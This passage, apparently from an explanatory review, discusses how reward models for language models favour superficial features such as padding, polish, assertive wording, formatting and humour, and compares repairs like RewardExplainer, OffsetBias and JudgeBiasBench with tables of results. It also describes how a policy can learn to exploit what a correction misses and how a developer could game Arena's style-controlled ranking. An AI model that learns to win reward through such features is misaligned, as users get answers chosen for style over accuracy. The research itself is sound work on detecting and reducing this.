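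Another language model then tests each reason by adding the feature to the lower-scored answer and removing it from the higher-scored one. The reason passes if the first score rises and the second falls. Further training makes the explainer more likely to propose reasons like those that passed. Even after this training, only 38 to 48% of its reasons passed both tests, compared with 35 to 38% for GPT-4o without special training.

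To look for biases, the researchers ran the explainer on 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. They kept the reasons that passed both tests and came from pairs where the model's scores contradicted the human label. GPT-5.5 merged these into six biases: padding, polished language, repeating the user's context, adding loosely related material, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty.

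The repair resembles the one in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. GPT-4o adds a bias to the rejected answer, and a second check confirms that the chosen answer is still better. The researchers mixed these targeted pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones. For comparison, they trained another copy of each reward model on the same total number of ordinary pairs. RewardHackBench tests whether a reward model resists superficial features, and JudgeBench tests its general accuracy:

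| Reward model | RewardHackBench: original | Ordinary pairs only | With targeted pairs | JudgeBench: original | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 58.6 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork V2 (1.7B) | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 70.7 | 70.3 |

Extra training on ordinary pairs produced 60 to 70% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. Targeted pairs mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, a separate test of biases, where they raised FsfairX's score from 62.6 to 70.4, while ordinary pairs raised it to 65.1.

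It is doubtful whether the sixth bias on the list should be corrected. A precise range can be false precision, but it can also be an honest estimate, and under the guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference* raters should favour answers that admit uncertainty. If a repair always puts such ranges in the losing answer, a reward model could learn to mark them down even when they are justified.

### One medical answer, plain and funny

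Suppose a user asks whether antibiotics can cure the flu. A developer who wanted to stop a reward model from rewarding jokes over facts could prepare four answers:

| | Plain | Funny |
|---|---|---|
| Right | No. Antibiotics kill bacteria, and flu is a virus. | No. Antibiotics kill bacteria, and flu is a virus. You might as well take them for a flat tyre. |
| Wrong | Yes. Antibiotics kill the flu virus within days. | Yes. Antibiotics evict the flu virus within days, and it doesn't get its deposit back. |

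Each row is a counterfactual pair, although a careful experiment would also match the lengths. Adapted to humour, the four methods would treat the answers differently:

| Method | Label or treatment |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual data | Labels the plain right answer better than the funny wrong one |
| ODIN | Keeps the raters' own label and tries to assign the joke's effect to a humour score, which the developer discards |
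| Neuron intervention | Adds no label and tries to score all four answers as if they were equally funny |
| RewardExplainer | Tests whether adding a joke raises the score and removing it lowers it, then uses the same label as counterfactual data |

Counterfactual data of this kind lack pairs in which a funny right answer beats a plain wrong one. If the joke is always in the losing answer, a reward model can get every added pair right by giving jokes lower scores, without learning anything about antibiotics. It might then score the plain wrong answer above the funny right one. To prevent this, the developer could add the missing pairs, so that a joke no longer predicts the label. The ordinary pairs that researchers mix in may include a few of these by chance.

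It isn't obvious how to label the two right answers. A developer who wants to measure medical accuracy should call them a tie, while one who wants answers that people enjoy might let raters choose between them.

### When a repair overshoots

In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) present a dataset of 8,504 pairs in which the worse answer has a critical error but an appealing style. They write that the dataset, as a collection of counter-examples, "naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction", and they advise using it only alongside other data.

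They added it to FsfairX's training and tested the result on 80 hand-made examples of six biases. The retrained model got 14 of the 17 length examples right, up from 7, and its RewardBench accuracy rose from 85.8% to 89.8%. But on the 12 examples where the wrong answer draws on a familiar idea, it got only 7 right, down from 11. In one, the question is what somebody means by "I was too shy. I just kept the ice there." The right answer is that the awkwardness remained, while the wrong one describes the usual idiom, breaking the ice. Twelve examples are very few, but the drop suggests that a repair aimed at style can make a reward model worse at recognising an unusual meaning.

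*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* introduces JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases, including length, formatting, assertiveness, sycophancy and sentiment. To test style biases, a language model edits pairs in which one answer is known to be better, adding the biasing feature to the worse answer and removing it from the better one. The main measure is the share of originally correct judgments that become wrong.

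The researchers trained reward models on rejected answers that contained subtle errors and had each bias deliberately added. In one model built on Llama 3.1, 9.3% of correct judgments became wrong, compared with 31.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy on JudgeBench was lower, at 56.6% compared with 60.6% after ordinary training, but its results on RewardBench were about the same.

The repaired reward model was also right more often on the altered pairs (83.7%) than on the original ones (77.2%). If it had ignored the added features, the two figures should have been similar. Most likely, it now penalizes those features, which helps on a test where the worse answer usually has them. The rewriting may also have made some of the worse answers worse in substance, which would make the altered pairs easier to judge.

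### Have these methods been tried on humour, arousal or novelty?

Most of the corrections target length, formatting, jargon or flattery. The sentiment test in JudgeBiasBench comes closest to covering emotional salience. In the paper's example, the right answer begins "Regrettably", while the wrong one calls its false claim "wonderful and exciting". Such changes made seven reward models misjudge between 5% and 15% of the pairs they had previously judged correctly. Attractive formatting made them misjudge between 20% and 50%.

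That comparison suggests cheerfulness is a smaller problem for reward models than layout. However, the example changes valence and arousal together, from calm regret to excitement, so it can't separate their effects. Some of the reversals are noise. Across all the biases tested on one strong reward model, 288 correct judgments became wrong, but 243 wrong ones became correct. The paper doesn't report results for each bias after the repair, so it is unclear whether sentiment had less influence.

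Park and colleagues considered a "kindness bias" after seeing judges prefer a wrongly sorted list that opened with "Sure!". They rejected it because it did not lower accuracy for most of their models, a test they applied to every suspected bias. A study by He and colleagues found that RM-Mistral-7B often favoured friendly, validating language, but this was not one of the six biases they repaired. Two of those six can involve emotion, because repeating the user's context can include its emotional framing and assertive wording can include urgency. The team did not measure emotional framing or urgency separately.

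None of these papers tested a correction on jokes, on arousal separately from valence, or on surprising ideas. A rewrite that changes the idea may also change which answer is correct, as in experiments on novelty.

### Correcting a ranking

An error in a correction does less damage in a ranking than in training. Suppose a lively tone adds 0.3 to an answer's score and a correction removes only 0.2. In a ranking, the remaining 0.1 gives a model that is always lively 52.5% of the votes against an equally good plain one, a lead of about 17 Elo points. In the ideal solution to RLHF with β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of a lively answer by 2.7. If the correction instead removes 0.4, the lively model trails by about 17 Elo points in the ranking, while training cuts the odds of a lively answer to about a third of their original value.

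A ranking also only needs to be right on average. Style control can deduct too much for a helpful table in one conversation and too little for a pointless one in another, but these errors may largely cancel out over thousands of votes. They don't cancel out in training, because the language model learns from the score of each answer and comes to produce more of whatever the correction missed. Gemma's extra exclamation marks may be an example.

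Arena can publish its rankings with and without style control and let readers choose between them. But a developer has to choose one reward for training, and that choice shapes the model users get. Changing the votes themselves affects both rankings and training, as Movva and colleagues found when they relabelled refusals on Arena.

Neither kind of correction checks facts, so neither would reveal the error in the funny answer about antibiotics if most voters had missed it.

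Correcting a ranking becomes more like correcting a reward model when developers train their models to do well in the corrected ranking. Arena's standard style control doesn't adjust for humour, so a developer who wanted a higher rank could train a model to give shorter answers with less formatting and more jokes.
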